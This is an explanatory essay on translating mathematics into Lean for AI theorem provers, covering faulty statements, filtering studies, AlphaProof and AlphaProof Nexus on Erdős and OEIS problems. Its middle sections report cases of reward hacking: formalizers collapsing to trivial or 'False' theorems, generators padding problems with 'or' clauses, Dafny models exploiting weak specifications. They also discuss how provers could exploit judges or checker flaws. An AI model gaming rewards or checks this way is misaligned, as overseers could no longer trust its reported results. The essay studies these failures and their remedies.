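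Filtering wouldn't solve this. If the formalizer translated 1,000 algebra problems and 1,000 combinatorics problems, and 81% of the algebra and 33% of the combinatorics translations were faithful (roughly the rates reconstructed earlier for AlphaProof), a perfect filter would leave 810 algebra statements and 330 combinatorics statements. Combinatorics would fall from half of the set to 29%, and the prover would have no more faithful combinatorics statements to practise on than before.

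The filter would free up the search time used on the 670 bad combinatorics statements, but whether that helps the prover depends on what was wrong with them. In the earlier tiling problem, a translation that places every hook on the grid leaves out part of the solution, but the prover still has to work out which rectangles hooks can tile, so removing that statement would also remove some useful practice. If the bad statements are trivial, removing them would lose no useful practice. Either way, the prover needs more combinatorics statements that are translated faithfully, which requires a better formalizer, more definitions in Mathlib or more translation by hand.

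### What happened when other teams filtered their data?

The most relevant experiment is by Xin and colleagues. They started with 869,659 informal problems from the web and had their model rate each formal translation as excellent, good, above average, fair or poor. Normally they discarded statements in the two lowest categories. For the experiment, they trained one copy of a base model on proofs of high-rated statements and another on the same amount of proof data from low-rated ones. Each model had 128 attempts at every MiniF2F problem. The table also includes the base model without this training and a version trained on Mathlib.

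| Training data | MiniF2F validation | MiniF2F test |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 25.4% | 27.5% |
| Mathlib | 30.3% | 31.2% |
| Low-rated statements | 41.4% | 38.1% |
| High-rated statements | 48.8% | 42.6% |

Training on low-rated statements helped the prover, though less than training on high-rated ones. The high-rated statements raised the number of test problems solved from 67 to 104. The low-rated ones, which the team would normally have thrown away, raised it from 67 to 93, about 70% as large a gain.

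However, the ratings didn't measure faithfulness. The model was asked whether a statement would interest the Lean community, based on criteria that included relevance to current research, depth and innovativeness. It was never asked to compare the statement with the original problem, so a faithful translation of an easy exercise could get a lower rating than an unfaithful but difficult statement. The experiment therefore mainly compares interesting statements with dull ones.

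The comparison may also favour the high-rated data. The team showed the rating model examples from the validation half of MiniF2F, so the model may have rated statements that resembled the benchmark higher. That would help explain why the gap is larger on the validation half (7.4 percentage points) than on the test half (4.5).

Training on Mathlib (see the Mathlib row) helped much less than training on machine translations, even though people wrote Mathlib and very few of its statements should differ from what their authors intended. The translated data contained 13 times as much text, but size can't be the whole explanation, because a sample of only 100,000 translated proofs, about 1% of the collection, was enough to reach 37.7% on the test problems. The translated problems came from school and undergraduate exercises, exams and competitions, much like those in MiniF2F. For this benchmark,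 practising on similar mathematics seems to have mattered more than having carefully written statements.

### Faults that got past the filter

The examples in the appendix of *DeepSeek-Prover* suggest that quite a lot of faulty material remained in the training data. In one, f(x) = x³ − ax − 1, and the claim is that if every x with f(x) ≤ 0 is less than −1 or greater than 1, then a = 3. But f(0) = −1 for every a, so x = 0 always violates the condition and the statement is vacuous. Xin and colleagues present it as an accurate formalization, and it does match their English version, which has the same flaw.

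They had a filter for contradictory hypotheses, but it couldn't have caught this example. The filter replaces a theorem's conclusion with `False` and tries to prove the result. If that works, the hypotheses contradict each other. Here, the impossible condition is part of the conclusion, which has the form "if the condition holds, then a = 3". The filter deletes the condition along with the rest of the conclusion, and the definition of f that remains is consistent.

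Another example uses two functions, F and f, that give binomial coefficients. Its main claim is that for a certain k there is an m such that, if F(m) has a given value, then m = k. The theorem is trivial because choosing m = k makes this claim true for any function F. The analysis below the example still calls the formalization "semantically faithful and effective".

A correction can also introduce a new fault. The filter caught a vacuous statement about a matrix with first row (a, b, c), whose determinant D was supposed to satisfy D² = 154. Xin and colleagues suggest a corrected version for any nonzero a, b and c, but it is false. The determinant is −a + 25b − 11c, which is 13 when all three numbers are 1, and 13² is 169.

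Although the training process produced such examples, the finished model solved 46.3% of the MiniF2F test problems with 128 attempts each, compared with 27.5% for the base model. This is decent evidence that a prover can improve a great deal despite faulty statements, though a cleaner set might have improved it further.

Xin and colleagues also added disproofs to the training data, including disproofs of statements that the model had mistranslated. They describe this as a way to enlarge the dataset, but they don't report what happens without it. They therefore didn't test whether disproofs are useful as practice, apart from their use in ending hopeless searches.

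### Why a clean comparison is difficult

Measuring the effect of unfaithful statements requires identifying them first, and automatic judges often miss them, as the gap between automated and expert scores for Herald's translations suggests. If a lenient judge filtered the training data, nearly all the faults would remain, so comparing a prover trained on that data with one trained on unfiltered data would reveal very little.

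Filters can also discard valid statements. *Goedel-Prover-V2* acknowledges that its filter may do this when the language model misjudges a statement. If the model misjudges unusual or difficult problems more often, filtering could make the training set less useful even as it removes faulty statements.

Checks that rely on Lean are more trustworthy but incomplete. The test by Lin and colleagues, which looks for problems where Lean accepts two different answers, flagged 5.4% of the statements across five datasets. It doesn't work on statements that don't ask for an answer. It also takes a lot of computation. Lin and colleagues ran one comparison on only the smaller of their two provers because the full version would have needed more than a million calls to Lean.

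The clearest case for filtering comes from software. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained language models to write programs in Dafny, a language whose built-in verifier checks whether a program meets its specification. The share of attempts that earned a reward rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, partly because the models exploited specifications too weak to require the intended program. The rewarded programs did meet their specifications, just as a Lean proof of a trivial theorem is valid, but the rising reward greatly overstated what the models had learned. After removing tasks with weak specifications, Tan trained models over several rounds of feedback and raised the pass rate from 9.7% to 31.1%.

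The two runs used different tasks and different training methods, so the difference between them doesn't measure the effect of filtering. Weak specifications are also a bigger problem in Dafny, because the model writes both the program and its proof and can satisfy a weak specification with an easier program. AlphaProof can't change the statement it has to prove. It can still earn easy rewards by proving trivial statements, but its schedule gives those statements very little weight once AlphaProof has mastered them.

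The supplement by Hubert and colleagues does not compare filtered with unfiltered statements for AlphaProof, or training with and without disproofs. A good test would take expert-checked statements, introduce errors into some of them, and train two provers with the same amount of search, one on the original set and one on the altered set. Both would then attempt new problems translated by hand. It is unclear whether the AlphaProof team ran such an experiment.

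## Could the formalizer or the prover profit from faulty statements?

The case for tolerating faulty statements depends on their being accidental. If a component earned more reward from faulty statements than from sound ones, training would produce more faulty ones, which would be much worse. This would be reward hacking, which means earning reward in a way that satisfies the measure but not its purpose. Whether this can happen depends on what each component is rewarded for.

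### Paying the formalizer for proofs

Suppose a team trains its formalizer by reinforcement learning and rewards it whenever the prover proves the resulting statement. This sounds reasonable, since a translation without a proof is often a bad translation. But the formalizer could then translate every problem like this:

```
theorem any_problem : 1 = 1 := by
  rfl
```

The prover succeeds every time, so the formalizer earns full reward on every problem. A faithful translation can never earn more, and it earns less when the problem is hard. If disproofs counted too, the formalizer would do equally well with "1 = 2", which the prover can easily disprove.

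AlphaProof's schedule wouldn't correct this. The matchmaker would soon give such statements a tiny weight, but the weight only controls how much search a statement gets. The formalizer would already have been rewarded, and the prover would run out of useful problems.

Something very similar happened when Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *FormaRL*, trained language models to translate problems into Lean. In one experiment, the reward depended only on whether Lean accepted the statement. The model quickly learned to answer every problem with the same irrelevant theorem, whose entire claim was `False`. Lean accepted 100% of these translations, because a statement doesn't have to be true to be well formed, but 0% matched the original problem. *Online Reinforcement Learning for Autoformalization* (2025) also reports that this reward leads to valid statements without meaningful content.

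### Paying for moderate difficulty

One way to rule out "1 = 1" is to reward only statements that the prover proves in some attempts but not all. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026) uses such a rule for a model that invents practice problems. The prover makes eight attempts at each problem. The reward is zero if all eight fail or the problem is among the easiest 30% of its batch. Otherwise it is 1 − s, where s is the share of attempts that succeed.

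The table applies both rewards to a formalizer that has to translate a hard olympiad problem.

| Translation | Successes in 8 attempts | Reward for success | Reward for moderate difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| "1 = 1" | 8 | 1 | 0 |
| Faithful, but too hard for the prover | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| An unrelated, messy inequality | 1 | 0.125 | 0.875 |

The new rule gives no reward for "1 = 1", but it still gives none for the faithful translation and now gives the most for the unrelated inequality. A formalizer can't make a hard problem easier without changing it, so the rule suits a translator less well than a model that is free to choose its own problems, such as a generator of variants.

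Even a generator can exploit this reward. When Bailey and colleagues trained their generator on it alone, the generated problems became needlessly complicated. Over 80% eventually had conclusions of the form "A or B or …", compared with less than 10% of the target problems, and the average conclusion grew to nearly ten times the normal length. This is probably because a prover needs to prove only one part of an "or" statement but has to work out which one. Adding parts can therefore make a problem harder without adding useful mathematics. The prover had more solvable problems to train on than before, but it didn't solve more of the target problems.

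The remedy was a second score, from a language model called the Guide. It gives up to five points for relevance to the target problem, two for a simple conclusion and one for having no redundant hypotheses. A statement with a very complicated conclusion gets zero overall. The generator's reward is this score multiplied by the difficulty reward. The Guide's score would not be enough alone, because "1 = 1" gets three points out of eight for being simple and free of redundancy. Only the difficulty reward brings it down to zero.

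With the Guide, the generated conclusions stayed about as short as those of the targets. The estimated share of the 3,323 targets that the prover would eventually solve rose from 65.5% to 67.1%, or by about 53 problems. This gain of 1.6 percentage points is small, but it is above the 1.1 points below which Bailey and colleagues advise caution. The percentages are extrapolated from fitted curves, but the version with the Guide was ahead throughout training, so the gain is probably real.

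Showing the generator an unsolved target mattered more. When the generator invented problems without seeing a target and without the Guide, the prover did no better than with ordinary reinforcement learning on the targets.

*STP* trains a language model as both prover and conjecturer. According to *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (2026), the conjecturer receives a theorem, its proof and a lemma used in that proof, and returns a related theorem. *LeanConjecturer* (2025) says STP aims for conjectures that are "barely provable" for the current prover. It also reports that these conjectures tend to cluster around certain topics, even when the starting theorems are varied. Bailey and colleagues ran STP on their own targets, and their method overtook it after about a million model outputs.

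### Checking the meaning

A more direct solution is to compare the Lean statement with the English problem. After the collapse into `False`, Huang and colleagues gave a reward only if Lean accepted the statement and a second language model judged that it matched the problem. Both checks were necessary. Without the Lean check, the formalizer copied English text into its answer. The judge approved 74.66% of these answers, but Lean accepted only 0.27%, and none passed both checks.

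With both checks, training on 859 informal problems without their Lean translations raised a small model's success rate on university textbook problems from 2.4% to 9.6%. Ordinary training on 25,200 pairs of problems and translations reached 7.5%.

*ReForm* (2025) uses the same two conditions. Its formalizer also critiques its own drafts and earns extra reward for accurate critiques, which discourages it from declaring a translation faithful too early.

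In Mathesis, Yu and colleagues instead add the rewards, giving one point if Lean accepts the statement and another if a judge approves the meaning. Under this rule, "1 = 1" earns one point. If a genuine attempt at a difficult problem has a 40% chance of passing Lean and a 50% chance of satisfying the judge, it earns 0.9 points on average, so the formalizer would do slightly better with "1 = 1". Yu and colleagues report good results with the sum, probably because their formalizer was already competent and the training method penalizes large departures from its starting behaviour.

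*SpecRL* (2026) deals with the same problem in software. Its model writes specifications for programs, and an empty specification that passes verification could score higher than a meaningful one that fails. *SpecRL* therefore gives zero reward to specifications such as `ensures true`, which guarantees nothing about the output, and `requires false`, which applies to no input.

In AIPROVER, where one model writes both the statement and the proof, Jana and colleagues give partial credit. A complete proof of the wrong theorem earns 0.30, while the right theorem with an unfinished proof earns 0.50. An attempt that Lean rejects earns only 0.05, so proving "1 = 1" would still score higher than a sincere attempt at the right theorem with a typing error.

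The second stage of Mathesis brings back part of the original incentive. It sends translations that pass both checks to a prover, then trains the formalizer to favour those the prover proves. Yu and colleagues intend this to align translation with the final goal of finding proofs. But if the judge approves both a faithful version and one that assumes its own conclusion, the prover is more likely to prove the circular one, and the formalizer is trained to favour it. The finished formalizer beat Kimina-Autoformalizer by 22% on problems from China's university entrance exam and by 5% on MiniF2F, so the second stage did no obvious damage. These figures don't show whether that stage made the formalizer favour easier readings.

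### How good is the judge?

When the reward depends on a judge, the formalizer can be rewarded for faulty translations that the judge accepts. Huang and colleagues tested their judge, DeepSeek-V3, on translations that a language model had deliberately altered. The judge rejected 98.57% of the altered translations from MiniF2F and 93.53% of those from ProofNet, a benchmark of undergraduate mathematics. It also rejected about 11% and 23% of the correct translations, respectively.

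Those error rates matter more when the formalizer gets several attempts. Huang and colleagues warn that with eight attempts, the chance of rejecting every wrong translation can fall to 52.31% on MiniF2F and 16.25% on ProofNet. These figures are the scores of a weaker judge, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, raised to the eighth power, which is valid only if its mistakes are independent. By the same calculation, the chances for DeepSeek-V3 would be 89% and 59%. Reinforcement learning could exploit a judge's mistakes more than eight random attempts would, because the formalizer learns to repeat whatever the judge accepted.

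Huang and colleagues looked for this effect by reviewing translations by hand. Of the translations by their formalizer that Lean had accepted, a language model approved 50.4%, while people approved 38.8%. For another formalizer, which had not trained on this reward, the figures were 37.4% and 25.0%. The gap was about 12 percentage points in both cases, so they found no evidence of reward hacking.

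The comparison is weaker because its language model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, while the main training judge was DeepSeek-V3. The formalizer could have learned to exploit DeepSeek-V3's mistakes, which Qwen wouldn't necessarily share. The higher score from human reviewers is more reassuring.

The quality of the training judge did matter. When Huang and colleagues trained the formalizer with the weaker judge, Qwen, instead of DeepSeek-V3, Lean accepted more of its first attempts at translating the textbook problems (28.5% instead of 18.6%), but fewer of the accepted statements matched the problem (41% instead of 52%). Qwen graded both formalizers' statements, which if anything should have favoured the formalizer trained with it.

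One printed example shows the kind of error a judge has to catch. The problem is to prove that a complex-differentiable function with a constant imaginary part is itself constant. The Lean version, written by a formalizer trained with both checks, includes the hypothesis that every set of complex numbers is open. This hypothesis is false, since a single point is not an open set, so the statement is vacuously true. It is unclear whether the judge accepted this translation.

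### Did AlphaProof reward its formalizer for proofs?

The generator of problem variants doesn't seem able to benefit from faulty statements. Bailey and colleagues write that AlphaProof's test-time training used a fixed Gemini model to generate variants. A fixed model can produce trivial or irrelevant variants, but it can't learn to produce more of them.

The drawback is that a fixed generator doesn't adapt to the prover. In the experiments by Bailey and colleagues, a fixed generator was better than none, but worse than even one trained without the Guide. The prover soon mastered the kinds of problems the fixed generator produced, which left it little useful practice. This may have mattered less for AlphaProof, because Gemini is much larger than their 7-billion-parameter model and could probably produce a wider range of variants.

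It is unclear whether the formalizer for the million training problems earned any reward from the prover's success. A diagram caption in Google DeepMind (2024) describes a formalizer network that translates the problems and a solver network that progressively trains itself. It describes only the solver as learning during the loop, which is weak evidence that the formalizer stayed fixed.

If the formalizer's training did not depend on the prover's results, the faulty statements were ordinary translation errors, and there was no reason for their share of the corpus to grow as the prover improved. If the formalizer was rewarded when its statements were proved, its training favoured making problems easier, for example by adding a hypothesis or leaving out the harder half of a question. Fine-tuning the formalizer on translations that the prover had managed to prove would have had the same effect.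 A reward for moderate difficulty would have favoured hard but irrelevant statements.

The formalizer's reported success rate of 60% on IMO problems is evidence against a severe collapse, since a formalizer that always wrote "1 = 1" would score zero. It doesn't rule out a milder bias, and it would be weak evidence if the team measured it before any such training.

### Looking for contradictions

AlphaProof's prover has fewer opportunities to cheat, because it can't choose or change its statements. When it proves a vacuous statement, the proof is valid and only the statement is faulty.

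Some teams keep vacuous statements on purpose. Bailey and colleagues used GPT-5 mini to check 5,000 machine-translated statements for their target problems, and removed the 1,677 it marked as unprovable. But they instructed it to count statements with contradictory hypotheses as provable, so any such statements stayed in the set, and proofs of them counted as successes.

The risk is that a prover learns to look for contradictions even in sound problems. How strongly AlphaProof's training would reward this habit depends on the matchmaker's weights.

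In the invented corpus from earlier, 10% of statements are interesting and 40% are fully proved. Suppose 5% of all statements are vacuous because of an obvious contradiction and are among those fully proved. Another 1% are vacuous because of a hidden contradiction that the prover finds only some of the time, so they count as interesting.

| Vacuous statements | Share of corpus | Weight | Share of attempts |
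|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious contradiction | 5% | 0.001 | 0.04% |
| Hidden contradiction | 1% | 1.0 | 7.7% |

Because solved statements get a low weight, AlphaProof gains almost no reward from quickly checking the hypotheses for contradictions. Each statement with an obvious contradiction supplies perhaps a dozen proofs early in training, and newer material gradually replaces them in the replay buffer. But the weights give statements with hidden contradictions nearly eight times their share of the attempts. If faulty data teaches AlphaProof a bad habit, it is more likely to be a long search for contradictions than a quick check.

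The prover's habit of looking for contradictions should correct itself to some extent. As the prover gets better at finding hidden contradictions, it reliably proves the statements that contain them, and their weight falls too. Most of its remaining practice then comes from statements where the search fails, so training reinforces the habit less. A steady supply of new vacuous statements would sustain it, but the main training corpus was probably fixed.

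A quick check for contradictory hypotheses also takes very little compute. To prove an inequality, `linarith` assumes the opposite and looks for a contradiction with the hypotheses. If the hypotheses already contradict each other in a simple way, the same call finds that too. A long search for a contradiction uses rounds of search that could have gone towards proving the conclusion.

We can't tell from the six proofs Hubert and colleagues published whether AlphaProof habitually looks for contradictions among a problem's hypotheses. Two of them begin by assuming that the conclusion is false, but this is ordinary proof by contradiction. An unsuccessful attempt to find contradictory hypotheses would appear mainly in abandoned branches of the search, which the supplement doesn't include. An experiment like the one proposed earlier, with one prover trained on clean statements and one on faulty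 ones, could test for this habit by counting how often each prover tries to derive a contradiction from the hypotheses of sound problems.

### Getting past the checker

A prover can also earn reward through a flaw in the software that checks its proofs, like the one in NanoProof's interface with Lean. This differs from exploiting a faulty statement, because the statement may be faithful while the proof is invalid. Rechecking each proof with separate software can catch invalid proofs, but not vacuous statements.

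A flaw in the checking software could damage training far more than a vacuous statement. A contradiction helps prove only the statement that contains it, but a method of exploiting the checker might work on any statement, so training would reward the network for using it everywhere. The matchmaker would then record sound, difficult problems as solved and almost stop scheduling them.

Such a trick should at least be easy to notice. The prover would appear to settle famous open problems, such as the accidental version of Goldbach's conjecture. It would also prove and disprove the same statements, which should never happen. AlphaProof searches for both proofs and disproofs, so such contradictions could show up in its training records. The supplement reports no such case, and the six proofs it prints are complete Lean theorems that others can recheck.

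## When does a faithful statement become indispensable?

During training, AlphaProof wastes some search on a mistranslated problem, though its proof may still be useful practice. A published result needs a faithful statement because people rely on what the statement means. If the Lean version of a famous conjecture has an extra hypothesis that makes it easy, a correct proof of that version can still leave the conjecture open.

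Faulty statements also make up a far larger share of a prover's successes than of the statements it was given. Suppose someone states 1,000 open problems in Lean, and 50 of them contain a mistake that makes them easy. If a prover settles 80% of the faulty statements and 1% of the other 950, it produces 40 spurious results and about 10 real ones. About 80% of its apparent successes are then spurious, though only 5% of the statements were faulty. These numbers are invented, but the effect occurs whenever faulty statements are easier to settle than sound ones. In training, the same 5% would hardly matter, because the matchmaker soon stops scheduling statements the prover settles easily.

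### Translating contest problems by hand

At the 2024 olympiad, the score depended on the statements of six problems, and Google DeepMind had people translate them by hand before giving them to the programs. Translating 80 million problems that carefully by hand would not be feasible.

The translators also had to stop AlphaProof from changing the question. For Problem 1 they left the answer blank, and Wieser mentioned "elaborator tricks" that kept AlphaProof from filling the blank with something that would change the type of the equation. A simpler equation shows the danger:

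```
7 / 2 = _
```

In Lean, 7/2 equals 3 for natural numbers, because division rounds down, and 3.5 for real numbers. If the blank in "7/2 = __" accepts any kind of number, a prover can fill in the natural number 3 or the real number 3.5, and Lean will interpret 7/2 using the same number type. Both equations are then true, so the prover's answer also determines which problem it has solved.

Fixing the answer's type still allows the earlier trick of answering with "all numbers that have the required property". Gowers and Myers marked AlphaProof's solutions at the olympiad, so they saw the answers it had filled in.

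In the same thread, Myers argued that formal contests for AI systems would need fixed conventions for translating problems, so that developers could practise on statements like the ones in the contest. His other way of finding mistakes in a statement, writing a proof, is impossible when the problem is unsolved.

### Open problems

Thomas Bloom's website lists more than 1,200 problems posed by Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, and his collaborators. In 2024, when a participant in Wieser's thread suggested them as a test for AI, Bloom warned that the wording was often very vague, because Erdős wanted to inspire interest in a topic rather than state precise conjectures. Another participant, Bhavik Mehta, gave examples. One problem is to find an "explicit construction", a term that is hard to define in Lean. Another is to "determine" a function, but the solution on the website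 doesn't describe the function completely.

About a year and a half later, a team at Google DeepMind tried hundreds of these problems with a system called AlphaProof Nexus. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov et al., 2026) describes how it works. The user supplies a Lean file with a theorem and `sorry` in place of the proof, and marks the parts the system may edit. These include the proof and, for a yes-or-no question, the answer. The rest of the statement is locked. At the end, a separate tool, SafeVerify, checks that the theorem is unchanged and that the proof adds no axioms.

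In the basic version of Nexus, Gemini 3.1 Pro edits the file, reads Lean's error messages and tries again. Many copies can do this independently. In the full version, ten agents share their unfinished proofs, a cheaper Gemini model ranks them, and the agents build on the most promising ones. They can also send smaller goals to AlphaProof, which returns a proof, a disproof or a report that it found neither. A disproof means that a step in the agent's plan is false.

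The team ran the full version on all 353 Erdős problems that the public collection Formal Conjectures contained in early February 2026. It solved nine, at a cost of a few hundred dollars each. After each solution, experts on the team checked that the Lean statement matched the original problem. Checking afterwards saves a lot of work because the experts read only the statements that Nexus settles, but Nexus may spend days on a faulty statement before anyone notices. It is unclear how many apparent solutions the experts rejected.

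The nine results cover only seven numbered problems, because problems 12 and 741 each contributed two parts, and the answer to the second part of problem 12 implies the answer to the first. The results for problems 26 and 138 settle variants of the main question, and Erdős didn't pose the variant of problem 26. A Lean statement can therefore match its entry in the collection exactly and still not be the question people associate with that problem number.

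### What does "density" mean?

Nexus solved two of the nine problems twice, because the word "density" has several meanings.

The natural density of a set of whole numbers is the limit, as N grows, of the share of numbers up to N that belong to the set. The even numbers have natural density 1/2. The numbers whose first digit is 1 have no natural density, because their share keeps rising and falling. They make up about 11% of the numbers up to 999, 56% of those up to 1,999, and 11% again of those up to 9,999. The low points approach 1/9, the lower density, and the high points approach 5/9, the upper density. Whether this set has "positive density" therefore depends on the definition.

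Part (i) of problem 741 concerns a set A and the set A + A of all sums of two members of A. If A + A has positive density, can A always be split into two parts whose own sums also have positive density? Nexus proved that the answer is no for natural density. Bloom then observed that Erdős probably meant upper density, and Nexus proved that the answer to that version is yes.

The second proof shows why the definition matters. It assigns the members of A to the two parts in alternating blocks, each much longer than everything before it. At the end of a part's block, that part's sums make up a substantial share of the numbers up to that point. The share can then fall during the other part's block, as it does for the numbers beginning with 1. This is enough for the sums to have positive upper density, but they would have a natural density only if the share approached a limit.

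Problem 125 concerns the sums of two numbers, one whose base-3 digits are all 0 or 1 and one whose base-4 digits are all 0 or 1. The question is whether these sums have positive density. Here too, Nexus first worked with natural density, and people then changed the wording to lower density. Nexus proved that the lower density is zero. Its proof uses nearly equal powers of 3 and 4 to find an endless series of ever larger ranges, where the share of sums in each range is at most 0.99 times the share in the one before.

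This correction can't have reversed the answer, because a set with lower density zero can't have positive natural density. But the new result doesn't settle whether the upper density is positive, as people pointed out on Bloom's website. If Erdős had meant upper density, Nexus would have left the question open.

A reviewer comparing the original Lean statements with the English could easily have approved them, because the fault was in the English and natural density is a reasonable reading of "density". The Lean statement of problem 741 had no value as a result, but its unexpected disproof helped people notice the fault.

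### Asking the author

The same thing happened with problem 57 on the mathematician Ben Green's list of open problems. The problem is to determine whether two spaces of functions on an abelian group (a group in which the order of addition doesn't matter) are the same. Nexus solved a version for real-valued functions, but Green told the team that he had meant complex-valued ones.

After people corrected the question, Nexus couldn't immediately solve the intended version. Numerical calculations then suggested a counterexample on a group with three elements. The team wrote a more specific statement in Lean, that this example disproves the conjecture, and Nexus proved it.

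When AI systems solved Erdős's problem 728 in January 2026, the wording on the website was vague and the intended interpretation was unclear, according to *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026). Erdős can no longer be asked what he meant. GPT-5.2 Pro supplied an informal argument, and Harmonic's prover Aristotle produced a Lean proof based on it. The paper calls this the first recognized Erdős problem that an AI system solved autonomously with no earlier solution found in the literature. Lean can confirm the proof, but whether it solves Erdős's problem also depends on how people interpreted the wording.

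### Testing machine translations

Tsoukalas and colleagues used machine-translated statements for a second set of open problems. The Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS) lists sequences of whole numbers along with formulas and conjectures about them. Gemini selected 500 of 2,649 open conjectures, rating them interesting, not famous, and suitable for automatic proof. A Gemini-based agent then translated them into Lean. Eight were incompatible with a new version of Lean, which left 492.

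Before attempting a conjecture, Nexus had to prove "test lemmas" showing that the Lean definition of the sequence gives the right opening terms. One of the conjectures it later proved concerns sequence A051293, which counts the nonempty subsets of {1, 2, …, n} whose average is a whole number. A definition with three test lemmas might look like this:

```
def a (n : ℕ) : ℕ :=
  ((Finset.Icc 1 n).powerset.filter
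    fun S => S.Nonempty ∧ S.card ∣ ∑ k ∈ S, k).card

theorem test_1 : a 1 = 1 := by decide +kernel
theorem test_2 : a 2 = 2 := by decide +kernel
theorem test_3 : a 3 = 5 := by decide +kernel
```

The definition counts the nonempty subsets whose size divides their sum. For n = 3 these are {1}, {2}, {3}, {1, 3} and {1, 2, 3}. The tests are easy to prove because Lean can go through all the subsets.

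Suppose the formalizer omits the condition `S.Nonempty`. The empty set has size 0 and sum 0, and 0 divides 0 in Lean, so the definition also counts the empty set. It then gives `a 1 = 2`, and the first test fails. Tests like these also catch many sequences that start at the wrong index, a mistake that caused trouble in the earlier translations by Kimina-Autoformalizer.

But a wrong definition can agree with the right one for a while. Suppose the formalizer writes "median" instead of "average":

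| n | Subsets with a whole-number average | Subsets with a whole-number median |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 5 | 5 |
| 4 | 8 | 10 |

All three tests would pass, and only a fourth would expose the mistake.

More tests wouldn't help if the definition is right but the conjecture is wrong. The conjecture about A051293 is that

aₙ = (2ⁿ⁺¹/n) · (1 + 1/n + 3/n² + 13/n³ + 75/n⁴ + 541/n⁵ + o(1/n⁵)).

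The term o(1/n⁵) is an error that becomes negligible compared with 1/n⁵ as n grows. If the formalizer wrote O(1/n⁵) instead, the error could be as large as any fixed multiple of 1/n⁵. The term 541/n⁵ would then fit inside the permitted error, so the statement would remain true even if 541 were replaced with 0 or a million. Every possible test lemma would still pass, because the definition of the sequence would be unchanged.

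The team therefore also reviewed the proved statements by hand. It accepted 44 of the 492 conjectures (9%) as correctly formalized and previously unproven. It is unclear how many other proofs the reviewers rejected, so we can't infer from the 44 how often the test lemmas missed a mistake.

Test lemmas work well for the OEIS because its entries list each sequence's first terms. Most contest problems have no such list, so this check would have been hard to apply to AlphaProof's training problems.

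### Which part of Nexus found the proofs?

After the main run, the team tried simpler systems on the nine Erdős problems that the full version had solved:

| System | Problems solved out of nine |
|---|---|
| Basic agent with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9 |
| Basic agent with a smaller model (Gemini 3.0 Flash or 3.1 Flash-Lite) | 0 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash with AlphaProof as a tool | 0 |
| AlphaProof alone, using tree search | 0 |

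The basic agent doesn't use AlphaProof. Its success and the smaller models' failure suggest that the results came mostly from using a strong general language model. Tsoukalas and colleagues see this as part of a shift from specially trained systems towards simple loops around general models.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to AlphaProof, which had about 64 TPU-hours per problem and didn't use TTRL. On the earlier benchmarks, its best results came from TTRL with up to 500 TPU-days. The nine problems are also a biased sample, because they are the ones that an agent built around Gemini had already solved, so they exclude any that only AlphaProof with TTRL could solve. Still, AlphaProof's ordinary search wasn't enough for these problems.

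AlphaProof was more useful as an assistant. In one published run on problem 125, Gemini answered no and split the argument into four claims. AlphaProof proved three in ten minutes but failed on the main one. Gemini broke that claim into smaller steps, and after several more edits AlphaProof proved every remaining goal.

Access to AlphaProof made the basic agent more efficient on two of the six problems for which the main comparison gives costs, including problem 125, and made no clear difference on the other four. The full version, which also shares unfinished proofs, cut costs by a factor of two to five on problems 125 and 138 but was about half as cost-efficient as the simpler agents on the others. AlphaProof's computation cost about $60 per problem.

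This supporting role may suit a prover that trained on faulty translations, because the goals it receives from a language model are also machine-written and sometimes false. Quickly disproving a false goal can stop the model from continuing with a bad plan.

Some newer systems still use special training. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) describes Aristotle, which reached gold-medal level at the 2025 IMO, as combining a fine-tuned proof-search model with informal reasoning. Seed-Prover 1.5, which learned to use tools during training, solved 11 of the 12 problems in the 2025 Putnam contest. The open-source Numina-Lean-Agent solved all 12.

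On longer tasks, agents have sometimes gone further. *LeanMarathon* (2026) reports that a system of agents formalized seven theorems about Erdős problems from two research papers. In a comparison by LeanMarathon's own developers, Aristotle failed on both papers after tens of hours. Lean can check all the proofs in the finished code, which is about 27,000 lines long, so a human reviewer can concentrate on the seven theorem statements and the definitions they use.

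The paper *h1* (2026) compares a newer prover, also called h1, with Nexus on six of the nine Erdős results. Its developers kept the locked parts of the statements and removed the proofs and answers. On problem 125, every attempt by h1 hit Lean's time limits.

People still supply many of the statements for such tests. *LEAP* (2026), which describes another agent system for Lean, thanks four people for formalizing its IMO-style problems. Two of them, Paul Lezeau and Calle Sönne, were among the Lean experts Google DeepMind credited for AlphaProof in 2024. The statements of the Erdős problems in *LEAP* came from Formal Conjectures, which Nexus also used.
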